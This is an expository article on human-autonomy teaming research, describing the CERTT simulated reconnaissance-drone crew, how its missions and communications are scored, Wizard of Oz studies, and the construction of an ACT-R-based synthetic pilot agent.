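# Synthetic Agent Teammates in Human-Autonomy Teaming Research

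## Teams, team cognition and agents in team roles

Human-autonomy teaming is the study of teams in which people and software agents hold separate jobs and need each other to finish a shared task. Much of what researchers know about it comes from one setup, a simulated reconnaissance drone with a crew of three. The pilot is a synthetic teammate, a software agent that fills a role a person would otherwise fill. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes how the crew divides the work. A human navigator plans the route and passes on limits for speed and altitude. The synthetic pilot controls heading, altitude and airspeed. A human photographer works the camera and settles with the pilot how high and how fast to fly over each target. All three communicate by text chat, and none can get a photograph alone.

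*Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a keynote talk to a defence conference (Cooke, 2019), reproduces part of a chat log from one of these crews. The synthetic pilot sends three messages, all of them questions. It asks which waypoint comes next and gets an answer just under a minute later. It then asks about the waypoint after that. The navigator first sends a speed limit for the current target, and the answer arrives about 140 seconds after the question (taking the log's time stamps to be in seconds). The pilot's questions are sensible and the English is fine. This research tries to answer questions such as whether a good human pilot would have needed to ask them, and whether the navigator would have kept a human waiting as long.

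"Team" has a fairly strict meaning here. Eduardo Salas and colleagues defined it in 1992 as two or more people who interact "dynamically, interdependently, and adaptively" toward a goal they share and value, each with an assigned role, for a limited time (quoted in Paris, Salas and Cannon-Bowers, *Teamwork in multi-person systems*, 2000). For the drone crew, the most important parts are the common goal, the distinct roles and the interdependence. An infantry soldier relies on a gun, a helmet and a map, but *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, does not count them as the soldier's team. Nor does it count a group of people who each report separately to an officer and receive separate orders, because no member's work depends on another's.

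The 1992 definition uses the word "people", so taken literally it also excludes the synthetic pilot. Human-autonomy researchers drop that word and keep the rest of the definition. Critics of the term "teammate" dispute this change.

Team researchers also distinguish taskwork from teamwork. Taskwork is doing one's own job, such as the pilot holding an altitude or the photographer setting the focus. Teamwork is everything that connects the jobs, such as telling the photographer about an altitude change before making it, noticing that the navigator has forgotten something, or covering for a colleague who has fallen behind. A person can be very good at taskwork but poor at teamwork. Team cognition is what a team knows and works out together. Some researchers locate it in shared mental models, which are similar and accurate understandings of the task, the equipment and one another. Cooke and others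 locate it in the team's communication, a theory they call interactive team cognition.

### Automation, autonomy and supervisory control

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review from the Air Force Research Laboratory and two universities, use the autopilot as an example of a machine that flies an aircraft but is not considered a crew member. A pilot sets its heading and altitude much as one picks a floor in a lift, and can easily check the result. They compare it with an autonomous drone that replaces the pilot's trusted wingman, the partner who flies alongside and gives protection, on a dangerous mission. The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases, but Lyons and colleagues expect the pilot to accept the autopilot without hesitation and recoil from the drone, because nobody can verify in advance that the drone will help when the pilot needs it.

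Lyons and colleagues describe automation as carrying out a narrow task that someone programmed beforehand, and as being of no use outside that task. They describe autonomy as making decisions without human control, adapting to changing demands, and having some authority over one's own actions. The National Academies committee treats autonomy as a matter of degree and asks whom a person or system is autonomous from, and what it is autonomous to do. A spacecraft that puts itself into safe mode when it detects a fault has high autonomy by the committee's test, but looks like automation by the standard of Lyons and colleagues, since an engineer wrote the rule in advance. Lyons and colleagues concede that the line between automation and autonomy depends on the human observer, because every machine runs on algorithms.

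In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, the drone researchers McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) give their own definition of autonomy as technology that can do both the essential taskwork and the essential teamwork of a human teammate. This definition is useful because it ties the word to a role on a crew, but it is slightly awkward because their experiments set out to learn whether the synthetic pilot can do the teamwork.

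In supervisory control, the older way of pairing people with capable machines, a person sets the goals, monitors the machine as it does the work, diagnoses problems and steps in when something goes wrong. In a team, the members depend on each other. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, point out that two musicians playing the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet, because neither affects what the other does. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, likewise put interdependence at the centre of designing machines that work less like tools and more like teammates. In the drone crew, the navigator cannot fly the aircraft and the pilot cannot plan the route. Cooke and colleagues say they wanted to test the agent as part of a team and not as "an object of supervisory control".

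Team members can depend on each other without having equal authority, as when a captain commands a co-pilot but also relies on them. The National Academies committee reports general agreement that a human should be in charge of any team that includes an AI system.

A human-autonomy team is at least one person and one autonomous agent with distinct, interdependent roles and a common goal. McNeese and colleagues describe humans and agents that interact "as coordinated units". The National Academies report, following Cuevas and colleagues (2007), defines a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The 2007 paper, *Augmenting team cognition in human-automation teams performing in complex operational environments*, uses an older term for much the same idea. "Human-AI team" and "human-autonomy team" mean the same thing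 for most purposes.

### Why the military paid for it

Team research began before software joined teams. According to Paris and colleagues, the first serious studies of how teams work date from the 1950s and 1960s and dealt largely with military crews, who act under severe time pressure and on incomplete information, and whose mistakes have grave consequences. Much of the later impetus for team research came from conspicuous failures, including aircraft accidents.

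The problem is larger in command and control, the work of directing forces from a distance. In *Cognitive Coordination on the Network Centric Battlefield*, a report to the Air Force, Cooke and Myers (2009) describe a web in which sensors send information to people, who filter it, combine it and pass it on until it reaches someone who can act. Everyone in the web has too much to read, and success depends on the right item reaching the right person in time. The drone crew is a small version of this web that fits in a laboratory. Cooke and Myers see the same structure in air traffic control and in the response to Hurricane Katrina.

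A trainee navigator needs a pilot and a photographer to practise teamwork, and it can be hard to get all three people together. A synthetic pilot is available at any hour. Experimenters have the same difficulty, and crews of three humans also vary enormously in how they behave. If one member is a program that sends and requests information in a prescribed way, the experimenter has far more control over what the other two encounter. Cooke and Myers give both availability and control as reasons for building the agent.

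These aims help explain why the synthetic pilot copies a human job. In her 2019 talk, Cooke advised designers not to replicate humans and their roles, then added the word "Exceptions?" A stand-in for training is presumably an exception, because it has to behave like the missing person. The armed services also have an interest beyond training. Lyons and colleagues note that, in theory at least, mixed teams would need fewer soldiers for a given mission.

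Funding followed these interests unevenly. The Air Force paid to equip the drone laboratory in 1997, and the Navy paid to update it in 2010. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded only the first two years of a planned three-year project on the synthetic pilot, so the project ended before the agent had flown with a human crew. An Office of Naval Research grant that ran from 2011 to 2016 funded the work that teamed the agent with people, while the Air Force Research Laboratory built the agent. By 2019, Cooke also listed the Army as a sponsor.

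### Ten challenges for a machine team player

Meanwhile, other researchers were working out what a machine must do to be a good teammate. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two basic properties. People must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, extended the list. They began with what people need to work together: an agreement to do so, mutual predictability, mutual directability and common ground. From these they derived ten challenges for machines. Several of their examples come from the cockpit, and *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, a longer chapter by four of the five authors, describes these cases in more detail.

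Mutual predictability has the best evidence. The longer chapter reports a simulator study in which pilots had programmed an approach to runway 24 Left, with altitude limits at points along the descent. Air traffic control then moved them to 24 Right. When a pilot entered the new runway, the flight computer deleted the altitude limits. A human colleague would have kept them because they still applied. The only sign of the deletion was that two indications disappeared from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed, 12 noticed but could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits, and two caught it in time.

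Directability means that one party can change what another is doing as conditions change. The flight computer in the runway case also falls short on directability, because it did more than the pilots asked when they redirected it. Flight management systems, the computers that store and fly an airliner's route, can also obscure the later effects of a change, so a pilot's choice at one point leads to an unexpected consequence further along.

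Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share, which let them talk in shorthand. In one of the chapter's cockpit cases, researchers gave an airline crew a simulated fuel leak in one wing, and the crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would upset the aircraft's handling, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. The aircraft was handling badly, but he was able to hold it level, and he assumed that the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real. The two pilots lost common ground over a one-word answer, and a program that takes words literally could lose it even more easily.

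Wing icing illustrates two more challenges for an agent, which should make its status and intentions obvious and help direct its teammates' attention. As ice builds up unevenly, the automation increasingly compensates for the lopsided lift, but the display doesn't show by how much. The crew may find out only when the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, and then has to take over an aircraft that is already difficult to fly. A human at the controls would have mentioned that holding course was getting harder. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but designers tend to set the threshold so low that the alarm sounds constantly or so high that it sounds when little time is left.

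The first item on the list is the Basic Compact, Klein, Woods and colleagues' term for the mostly unspoken agreement to work toward shared goals, repair misunderstandings and warn the others before dropping out. An autopilot that hands over an iced-up aircraft without notice in effect breaks the last of these commitments. The other five challenges require an agent to model its partners' intentions and recognise when they are in difficulty, read their signals (such as a pause or a quickening pace), negotiate goals when the situation changes, treat plans as open to revision, and limit the time and effort everyone spends on coordination.

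Some of these requirements conflict. An agent that adapts to its partner's working style becomes harder to predict, which may make the partner reluctant to adapt in return. The incidents and the simulator study give good reason to think that automation fails people in these ways, but nobody had built an agent that met all ten requirements and tested whether its crew did better. Klein, Woods and colleagues thought such an agent was a long way off. In their view, no automation that existed in 2004 or was expected soon could enter fully into the Basic Compact, and the most they could imagine was a machine that took part as a young child or a novice might.

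### The question the field asks

An agent that does its own job well may still be a poor teammate. Johnson and Vera (2019) call the lack of "teaming intelligence", roughly the knowledge and skill to manage interdependence, one of the most prominent gaps in intelligent systems. Before their experiments, Cooke and colleagues expected the synthetic pilot to do better on its own than as a team player. They expected it to send and request information at the wrong moments, give teammates poor backup, fail to adjust to differences between them, and interrupt at bad times. A team's score is not enough to judge its teamwork because, as Paris and colleagues point out, a flawed process sometimes produces a good result. The experimenters therefore had to record how the crew communicated as well as how many targets it photographed, and to compare crews that had a synthetic pilot with all-human crews.

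## The simulated drone crew used in the experiments

These comparisons took place in the Cognitive Engineering Research on Team Tasks (CERTT) laboratory. The designers of its simulator drew on an analysis by Gugerty and colleagues of how ground crews at Indian Springs, Nevada, operated the Predator, a military reconnaissance drone. *The Role of Individual and Team Cognition in Uninhabited Air Vehicle Command-and-Control* (Cooke, DeJoode et al., 2004) describes the simulator as a middle ground between the field, where experimenters control very little, and the artificial tasks common in psychology laboratories. The designers kept the planning, replanning and coordination but left out most of the Predator's buttons and dials. A newcomer needs only about an hour and a half of training before joining a crew.

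The crew has up to 40 minutes per mission to photograph as many ground targets as it can. Normal missions have 11 to 13 targets and the hard one has 20. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) explains that the targets lie inside restricted zones, each with its own entry and exit waypoints (named points on the map). The navigator therefore can't just connect the targets by the shortest path. The crew loses points for flying close to a hazard waypoint.

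For roughly the first ten years, crews talked over headsets. Cooke and Myers moved them to text chat, partly so that the planned software pilot wouldn't have to recognise speech and partly because military operators were using chat more and more. A button lights up when a message arrives, and the recipient holds down a key to read it. The software logs when each message is sent and when it is read. The average gap was 10.5 seconds, a delay that speech doesn't have. Ten voice crews scored somewhat higher than ten chat crews in every normal mission, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Photographers' individual scores were reliably higher with voice. Chat also makes silence ambiguous, because a teammate who hasn't answered may not have opened the message yet.

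The 2010 rebuild, CERTT-II, has four consoles for crew members and four for experimenters. The old task software ran badly on the new machines, and a communications fault could force the crew to restart a mission. According to Cooke and colleagues, the programmers rewrote the software so that a person or a program could take any of the three roles. They reproduced the original screens exactly, which should make it easier to compare newer results with older ones.

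### One target, message by message

Suppose the next target is a waypoint called KEL. (The name, numbers and messages in this example are illustrative, in the style of the samples that Cooke and colleagues gave their participants.) At this point only the navigator knows that KEL comes next. The pilot controls the aircraft but doesn't know where to go, and the photographer knows what a good picture requires but can't bring the aircraft within range.

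In the Information step, the navigator writes to the pilot, "Next waypoint is KEL, a target. Airspeed 150 to 250. Altitude 2,000 to 4,000. Effective radius 5." The effective radius is how close the aircraft has to get to the waypoint.

The pilot turns toward KEL at 2,500 feet and an airspeed of 200. Both settings are within the navigator's limits, but the photographer's camera settings for KEL only work from higher up, so the photographer writes, "I need you above 3,000 feet for KEL." The pilot answers, "Climbing to 3,200 for KEL, staying at 200." This exchange is the Negotiation step, in which the pilot has to satisfy both the navigator's limits and the photographer's. If the photographer had asked for 4,500 feet, the pilot would have had to refuse because of the navigator's ceiling, and the photographer would have had to look for camera settings that worked lower down.

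Once the aircraft is in range, the photographer takes the picture, compares it with printed examples of good and bad photos, and tells both teammates, "Good photo of KEL. Go on." Without this Feedback step, the pilot wouldn't know whether to leave or circle back, and the navigator wouldn't know whether KEL was finished.

The order of the three steps is fixed, but crews can vary the timing considerably. A navigator can send the limits for KEL while the photographer is still busy with the previous target, and the pilot and photographer can agree on an altitude on the way. The coordination score used in later analyses comes from the timing of these steps. Sending information early can cause confusion about which target a request refers to. Cooke and colleagues warned participants about a photographer who asks for more altitude without naming the target, just after the navigator has started describing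 the next waypoint. The pilot may then apply the request to the wrong place.

### Scoring the mission and the target

Every crew starts a mission with 1,000 points. The software subtracts weighted penalties for time spent with warnings or alarms showing on the crew's consoles, for reaching important waypoints too slowly, and above all for taking too few good photographs per minute. Novices lose most of their points. In the comparison of chat and voice crews, the ten chat crews had a median score of 310 over the normal missions.

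Cooke and colleagues describe the revision that introduced "per minute" in their 2004 report. The earlier score used the proportion of targets photographed, so a crew that photographed 9 out of 9 in a normal mission scored higher than one that photographed 12 out of 20 in the hard mission. If both crews used the full 40 minutes, their rates are 0.225 and 0.3 photographs per minute, which correctly ranks the second crew higher. The same revision removed penalties for fuel, film and route order from the team score, because each depends on only one role. However, Cooke and Myers describe the team score once without these penalties and once with them, so comparing crews within an experiment is safer than comparing totals from different ones.

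Each member also gets an individual score. The pilot, for example, loses points for time spent in an alarm state and for straying off course. After each mission the crew sees all of these scores beside the averages of earlier crews, which may well change how they behave.

Target processing efficiency measures how well the crew handles a single target. Johnson and colleagues give the rule:

efficiency = 1,000 − seconds spent inside the target's radius − 200 if the crew misses the photo

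The score can't go below zero. A crew that settles its altitude on the way to KEL, enters the radius and has a good photograph after 90 seconds scores 1,000 − 90 = 910. A crew that starts negotiating only once inside the radius and needs 160 seconds scores 840. A crew that gives up after 90 seconds without a photograph scores 1,000 − 90 − 200 = 710.

By this measure, a crew that is already 90 seconds in should stay as long as it expects to succeed within another 200 seconds, since 1,000 − 290 is also 710. The mission score may favour leaving. Forty minutes allows 200 seconds for each of 12 targets, including flying time, so spending an extra 200 seconds over KEL means photographing roughly one fewer target. A crew can therefore do well on one score and badly on the other. When two crews both get their photographs, a 50-point difference in efficiency means the lower-scoring crew took 50 seconds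 longer per target, which is a lot on this schedule.

### Rating and counting the talk

Experimenters can't tell from these numbers why a crew was slow, so they also watch the messages and rate the crew's process at each target from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). They consider whether the right information went to the right person in the right order, whether it arrived in time given the aircraft's distance from the target, and whether it was clear enough that nobody had to repeat it.

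These ratings are somewhat unreliable. In the experiment that tested the software pilot, two experimenters rated every target independently, and Cooke and colleagues report "fair" agreement of 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters presumably also knew which kind of pilot each crew had, since they were running the session.

Counting particular kinds of message works better. In the same experiment, agreement on eight kinds of verbal behaviour was 0.77. Johnson and colleagues sorted five such behaviours into pushes and pulls. Pushes were status updates, suggestions and plans for what to do later, while pulls were questions about a teammate's status and repeated requests. Their two coders reached agreement of 0.83 for pushes and 0.87 for pulls. The anticipation ratio is the number of pushes divided by the number of pulls, so a crew with 36 pushes and 24 pulls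 has a ratio of 1.5. A higher ratio is meant to show that people anticipate what their teammates need and send it before anyone asks.

The ratio of pushes to pulls can mislead. If a crew makes 36 pushes in each of two missions but its pulls fall from 24 to 12, its ratio doubles from 1.5 to 3, although nobody has volunteered anything more. The members may no longer have needed to ask, or they may have given up on a teammate who never answered, which is a real possibility when the teammate is a machine. A repeated request also counts as a pull by the person asking, even if the fault lies with the person who ignored the first request. Pushes are not always helpful either. In an earlier experiment with all-human crews, Cooke and colleagues found that crews making more suggestions did worse at their targets, though a crew in trouble probably attracts more advice. The ratio is most useful alongside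 the raw counts and a performance score.

### Roadblocks

A crew with a settled routine can look well coordinated until something changes, so the experimenters plan surprises, which they call roadblocks. A new target may appear mid-mission, a target may be disguised as a hazard, or messages from one member to another may stop getting through. The experimenters use the crew's response to measure team situation awareness, which is whether the team notices a change in time and the right members deal with it.

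This measure replaced one based on questions. In the experiments that Cooke and colleagues reported in 2004, an experimenter interrupted at random moments to ask each member, for instance, how many targets the crew would have photographed by the end, and checked whether the answers were correct and whether they matched. A roadblock instead tests what people do. If the photographer's messages stop reaching the pilot, for example, the photographer has to notice and the navigator has to pass the messages on, but the pilot needn't do anything about the fault. If all three drop their work to investigate, they have noticed the problem but handled it badly, because only the members who are absolutely necessary should act.

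Communication faults were poor roadblocks in chat. In their all-human chat experiment, Cooke and colleagues found that the faults went "largely unnoticed", since people used to delayed replies don't find a missing one strange, and they left the measure out of their results. A new target works better because somebody has to act on it. Comparisons between crews are still uneven, though, because the aircraft's position triggers each roadblock, so slower crews meet fewer of them. The analysts allowed for this by counting how many roadblocks each crew overcame out of those it triggered, but faster crews may still have faced a different mix.

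### A person playing the machine

Some experiments in this simulator used a real software pilot, while others used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the machine. Johnson and colleagues told their navigators and photographers that the pilot was a "synthetic" agent, but a trained member of the research team played the role from another room. This person followed a script that specified what to write, when to write it and how to choose the flight path. The researchers chose the pilot's role because the pilot deals constantly with both the navigator and the photographer, and because a real agent already existed for it.

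The method lets researchers study an agent without spending years building it. They can also change one behavior at a time, such as how many seconds the pilot waits before asking for missing information. The pilot can make planned mistakes, whereas real software seldom fails when researchers need it to. A slide in Cooke's 2019 talk describes a hidden pilot who "failed in specific ways at specific times", so every crew could meet the same failure at the same point.

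The weakness is that the "agent" is only as machine-like as its script. Cooke and colleagues warned participants that a pilot with limited English would probably not recognise "haere" as a misspelling of the waypoint H-area, partly because it looks so much like "here". A person playing the pilot would understand it at once, so the script has to tell that person to be confused, and its writer has to have thought of the problem. Real agents also fail in ways that nobody planned. In four missions of the experiment with the software pilot, it stopped interacting with its crew, even when the humans sent well-formed messages on time. A Wizard of Oz study can show how people respond to behaviour they attribute to a machine, but not whether any actual machine behaves that way. The scripted pilot in the 2021 study, unlike some agents, didn't learn from experience.

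The deception can also fail. In their all-human chat experiment, Cooke and colleagues told half the crews that the pilot was synthetic, although every crew's pilot was an ordinary participant with no script for acting like a machine. When asked afterwards whether they had ever suspected a human pilot, 90% of the navigators and photographers in those crews said yes. The researchers point out that the question was leading and may have prompted people to guess, so it is unclear how many participants believed the story while they were flying.

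### Students and trained crews

Most of the people in these crews were university students, and the more recent experiments paid them $10 an hour. The experiment with the software pilot had 70 participants aged 18 to 38, of whom 60 were men. A typical session took seven hours, including training, five missions and questionnaires.

Crews improve with practice, but their scores level off after about four missions, or two hours and 40 minutes of flying, according to Cooke and colleagues (2004), who saw this pattern across their experiments. They argue that the improvement must be in teamwork, because each member had already reached a set standard at the individual job before the first mission. This is plausible, but part of the gain may come from practice at the job, since Cooke and Myers later found that pilots' individual scores were still rising between the second and third missions. In one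 early experiment, a break of several weeks hurt performance, especially among the weaker crews.

A seven-hour session is good for comparing one kind of pilot with another. The researchers assign strangers to crews and conditions at random, so a large and consistent difference between conditions probably comes from the pilot. Small differences are harder to detect. Johnson and colleagues calculated that they needed nine crews in each of three groups for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and they used ten per group. An experiment of that size can easily miss a modest effect, so "no significant difference" between two kinds of crew is weak evidence that they perform equally well.

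It is much harder to say how far the results apply to trained crews. Cooke and colleagues wanted working Predator crews as a benchmark, but they are always hard to recruit, and the Iraq war made it harder in 2003. The researchers instead used five teams whose members already knew how to work together, some of them from playing networked video games. Several of these teams learned the task faster than the usual teams of strangers, apparently because of their history together. Five teams is a very small sample, but the result suggests that established crews can perform better than the student crews did.

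A synthetic pilot might affect student and experienced crews differently. Students are still working out how to coordinate, which is probably when a teammate's habits influence them most. A crew with years of drilled procedure might be less affected by a pilot that rarely volunteers information, or might quickly find such a pilot intolerable. The five experienced teams don't provide evidence on this, because all of them flew with human pilots.

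## How the synthetic pilot was built

Jerry Ball, Christopher Myers and others at the Air Force Research Laboratory spent more than a decade working on the software pilot. Their main journal articles about it are *The Synthetic Teammate Project* (2010) and *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Team Training* (2019). They wanted a program that flies and chats much as a person does, including human slowness and lapses. Myers (2016), in *Maintaining Team Training Efficacy with Autonomous Synthetic Teammates*, gives two reasons. The first is that a trainee who practises with a flawless, instant partner will expect the same of real colleagues, who forget things. The second, more speculative reason is that a program held to the known limits of human thinking may learn to handle language sooner than one without them, because language is a human skill.

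### ACT-R

The designers built the pilot in ACT-R, a theory of human thinking that the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues wrote as a computer program. ACT-R has separate modules for vision, hand movements, memory, the current goal and the problem at hand. Each module shares its contents through one or more buffers, each of which holds a single item. The memory module may contain thousands of facts, but the rest of the system can use only the one most recently retrieved.

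A central set of rules reads the buffers and changes them. Each rule, or production, pairs a condition with an action. In plain English, one of the pilot's rules might look like this:

> IF the goal is to change the altitude, and the altitude setting now matches the desired altitude,
> THEN look at the Enter button.

Another rule then clicks the button. Only one rule can run at a time, and each takes at least 50 milliseconds of simulated time, so the designers can compare how long the program takes to do a task with how long people take.

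Myers, in *An Account of Model Inspiration, Integration, and Sub-task Validation* (2009), shows how far they took this. The pilot changes altitude with buttons that add or subtract 1,000 or 100 feet. The agent uses the large buttons as far as it can without passing the target and finishes with the small ones, so going from 2,500 to 3,200 feet takes seven clicks. (Jumping to 3,500 and coming back down would take four, but over many settings neither strategy has an advantage.)

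Selecting a waypoint is more laborious. The pilot steps through an alphabetical list of 109 names, one at a time, and has to decide which direction to go. If the list shows BEP and the pilot wants BEO, it compares the names letter by letter until it reaches P and O. It then retrieves from memory the stretch of the alphabet that contains both letters and goes through it until it reaches one of them. Its memory divides the alphabet into six such stretches, which follow the phrasing of the alphabet song. Comparing the names could have been done in one line of code if the only goal had been a working autopilot.

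The designers took some shortcuts. An ordinary function outside ACT-R does the arithmetic for altitude, airspeed and course, so the agent never miscounts. The 2009 version also didn't account for compass courses starting again at 1 after 360. To change course from 350 degrees to 10, it would have clicked down 34 times in steps of ten, whereas a person could click up twice.

Myers compared the program with five people, each of whom set the airspeed, altitude, course and waypoint 20 times. The number and timing of the program's clicks followed theirs closely, with an r² of 0.98, though the match was poorest for course. This is good evidence that the program worked the controls at a human pace. The comparison did not test teamwork, because Myers gave the people and the program the values to enter, so they didn't have to get them from a teammate.

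### One message through the agent

The agent has four components: language comprehension, a situation model, task behaviour, and language generation with dialogue management. They share one memory and one set of rules. Only one rule can run at a time, so the components take turns. Each keeps control until it finishes, and then any other component with work to do can take over. Only the situation model can interrupt at any point.

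Suppose the navigator sends the limits for KEL, the target in the earlier example, in the form the experimenters asked for: "The next waypoint is KEL. It is a target. The airspeed restriction is from 150 to 250. The altitude restriction is from 2,000 to 4,000. The effective radius is 5."

Language comprehension receives this text through the vision module. For each word, the letters and groups of three letters on the screen activate every stored word that contains them, and the agent selects the most active one. Freiman and Ball explain in *Improving the Reading Rate of Double-R-Language* that this lets the agent recognise "altitde" as "altitude". A second step compares the selected word with the text and can split "yougo" into two words. If no stored word is close enough, the agent treats the input as unknown.

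The language comprehension component fits each word into a grammatical structure as it arrives and never restarts the sentence. After "the altitude", it treats "altitude" as the main noun. When "restriction" follows, that becomes the main noun and "altitude" becomes its modifier. Ball, Heiberg and Silber work through a harder phrase, "no airspeed or altitude restrictions", in *Toward a Large-Scale Model of Language Comprehension in ACT-R 6*. "Airspeed" starts as the main noun and "altitude" joins it, then both become modifiers of "restrictions" when that word arrives. The component passes the finished structure to the situation model.

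Freiman and Ball put the agent's original reading rate at 96 words a minute, against 200 to 300 for an adult. At that rate, the 30-word KEL message would take about 19 seconds to read, compared with 6 to 9 for a person, and the agent can't work the flight controls while it is reading. To speed up reading, Freiman and Ball let the agent take in up to 12 letters at a glance and treat some common pairs, such as "to go", as single units. This cut the time for "take us to h-area" from 2.8 seconds to 1.74, or about 138 words a minute. The agent's times are all simulated. The computer itself was also slow, because it had to calculate the activation of thousands of words one after another. Cooke and Myers describe moving the agent's memory into a database to speed this up.

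The situation model links the words to what they refer to in the task, such as "KEL" to a waypoint. It stores the limits alongside the aircraft's position and current settings, and task behaviour updates it whenever a setting changes. The other components use this information about the mission.

Task behaviour handles every setting in three steps, which Cooke and Myers call checking, obtaining and changing. For KEL, the agent first checks the pilot's display and finds a different waypoint queued. It then obtains the right name from the situation model and changes the setting by clicking through the list. It sets course, airspeed and altitude in the same three steps. If the agent can't find a value in its memory or on the display, it obtains it by asking a teammate.

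### Deciding whether to write

The agent may send a message because it is missing a value or because it owes a teammate an answer. The dialogue manager classifies messages by function. It treats "Can I proceed to the next waypoint?" as a question that checks something, and any question creates an obligation to reply. It keeps separate records of the agent's obligations to its teammates and of theirs to the agent. The second record should also help the agent interpret short replies. If the agent has asked for the speed limits and the navigator answers "50 to 200", the open question shows what the numbers refer to. A timer stops the agent from repeating a question or a piece of information too soon.

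Once the agent has decided to write, it chooses from a stock of complete messages with one or two blanks to fill. It ranks the messages by rules about what makes a good one. These rules can conflict, and their order of importance depends on the situation, so the wording varies somewhat. Language generation is the least human part of the design. Cooke and Myers acknowledge that they relaxed the psychological constraints on it and on dialogue management to get a complete system running.

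The dialogue manager can push information as well as pull it, but missing values and unanswered questions are poor indicators of what a teammate will soon need. The series of questions in Cooke's chat log is roughly what one would expect from a program that writes in response to such gaps.

### The solo tests

The finished agent had 2,400 productions and a lexicon of 58,000 words, and Cooke and colleagues call it one of the largest cognitive models ever built. Franz's *Synthetic Teammate*, a project description on a software company's website, describes an earlier version with more than 1,500 productions. Most ACT-R models simulate one small laboratory task for a few minutes, but this one had to fly a series of 40-minute missions.

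Cooke and colleagues report that before the synthetic pilot joined human crews, it was 95% accurate at part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The best systems of the time reached 97%, but on text already split into words and punctuation, while the synthetic pilot had to do the splitting itself. It also beat a leading system on a sample of real chat from the simulator.

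An accuracy of 95% per word is impressive for a hand-built program, but errors add up over a whole message. If errors were independent, the agent would label every word correctly in about 70% of seven-word messages and only about 21% of 30-word ones. Many labelling errors are harmless, and simple sentences probably produce fewer errors. But a program can label every word correctly and still apply an altitude limit to the wrong waypoint.

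Over 120 test runs, the agent averaged 889 points as a pilot, compared with 767 for the students who flew as pilots in the later experiment. But when the agent flew with people, it averaged about 608.

The score of 889 came from missions with "lightweight agents", simple programs that played the navigator and the photographer. They sent the information a pilot needs in a form the synthetic pilot could read, presumably on time and without the mistakes human teammates make, such as misspelling waypoints, forgetting the radius or changing their minds mid-sentence. The human pilots scored 767 with human teammates. A fair comparison would have paired human pilots with the lightweight agents too, and they might well have scored above 767.

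The pilot's individual score also depends on the rest of the crew. A pilot that learns the next waypoint late, or misunderstands it, strays off course and loses points however well it handles the controls. Scripted partners remove most of that risk, so the 120 runs mainly tested the agent's flying and its ability to read messages that suited it. More runs would have made the average more precise but tested nothing else. Lightweight agents are still useful for finding faults before people get involved, and Myers lists them among the minimum requirements for building a synthetic teammate.

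### Contact with people

The team's first problem was connecting the agent, which ran at an Air Force base in Dayton, Ohio, to the drone simulator in Mesa, Arizona. Firewalls and restricted access to the Air Force network made this so difficult that the team eventually moved the agent's hardware and software to Mesa.

The simulator's failing task software caused further delay. Programmers rewrote it but kept the original screens, probably because the designers had built the agent to fit the software, down to a copy of the pilot's displays. In 2009 Cooke and Myers hoped to start flying the agent with human crews that summer, but it took several more years.

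Language was the harder problem. Ball and colleagues had studied three transcripts of voice crews, averaging 2,300 utterances each. Together they contained only about 1,300 different words, far fewer than a lexicon of 58,000. But on average 27% of the words in each transcript appeared in neither of the others, and people combined ordinary words in awkward ways. One pilot asked, "Do I need to change my airspeed? I mean my altitude."

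The chat messages contained misspellings and severe abbreviations. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* (2021), a later study from the Air Force Research Laboratory, gives the example "s 200-500 a 1000-2000 r 5". A human pilot who has flown with this navigator for an hour knows that these are the limits on speed, altitude and radius for the next waypoint. Without that history, "a" could just as well mean airspeed.

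Project researchers flew trial missions with the agent and adjusted it after each round, but it still couldn't handle everything people wrote, so Cooke and colleagues gave participants templates to follow, like the five-sentence message about KEL. Photographers got shorter ones, such as "Raise altitude above 3000 for H-area." The instructions warned against abbreviations and told navigators to put everything about a waypoint into a single message. When the information was spread over several messages, the agent couldn't work out what a reference meant, a problem the obligation records evidently didn't solve.

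Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that they could have spent longer on the agent's English, but they were anxious to get to the deeper questions about how the team interacts. That is a reasonable choice for an experiment on coordination, but it means the agent worked with teammates who had instructions on how to talk to it, which is an easier test than joining an ordinary crew.

The all-human crews in the same experiment also got the single-message rule. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* reports that the rule clearly affected how they wrote. In all three kinds of crew, about 90% of the navigators' messages about limits covered the full set, even where some limits didn't apply, compared with 40 to 50% in an earlier experiment with voice crews. Crews without the rule also settled on different orders for speed, altitude and radius, while almost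 every crew with the rule used the order in the sample message.

The Air Force researchers suggest that being free to develop such routines may have helped an earlier set of chat crews do better than some crews in this experiment. If so, the rule held back the all-human crews and made the synthetic pilot look slightly better. The effect may be small, because the rule banned spreading a waypoint's limits over several messages, which even the crews without the rule seldom did.

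Myers advises developers to connect an agent to its simulator early, avoid building the components in isolation, and start without waiting for samples of real chat. He estimates the cost at millions of dollars. Even if replacing one person in three cut the cost of training by a third, he thinks it would probably take more than a decade to recover the money.

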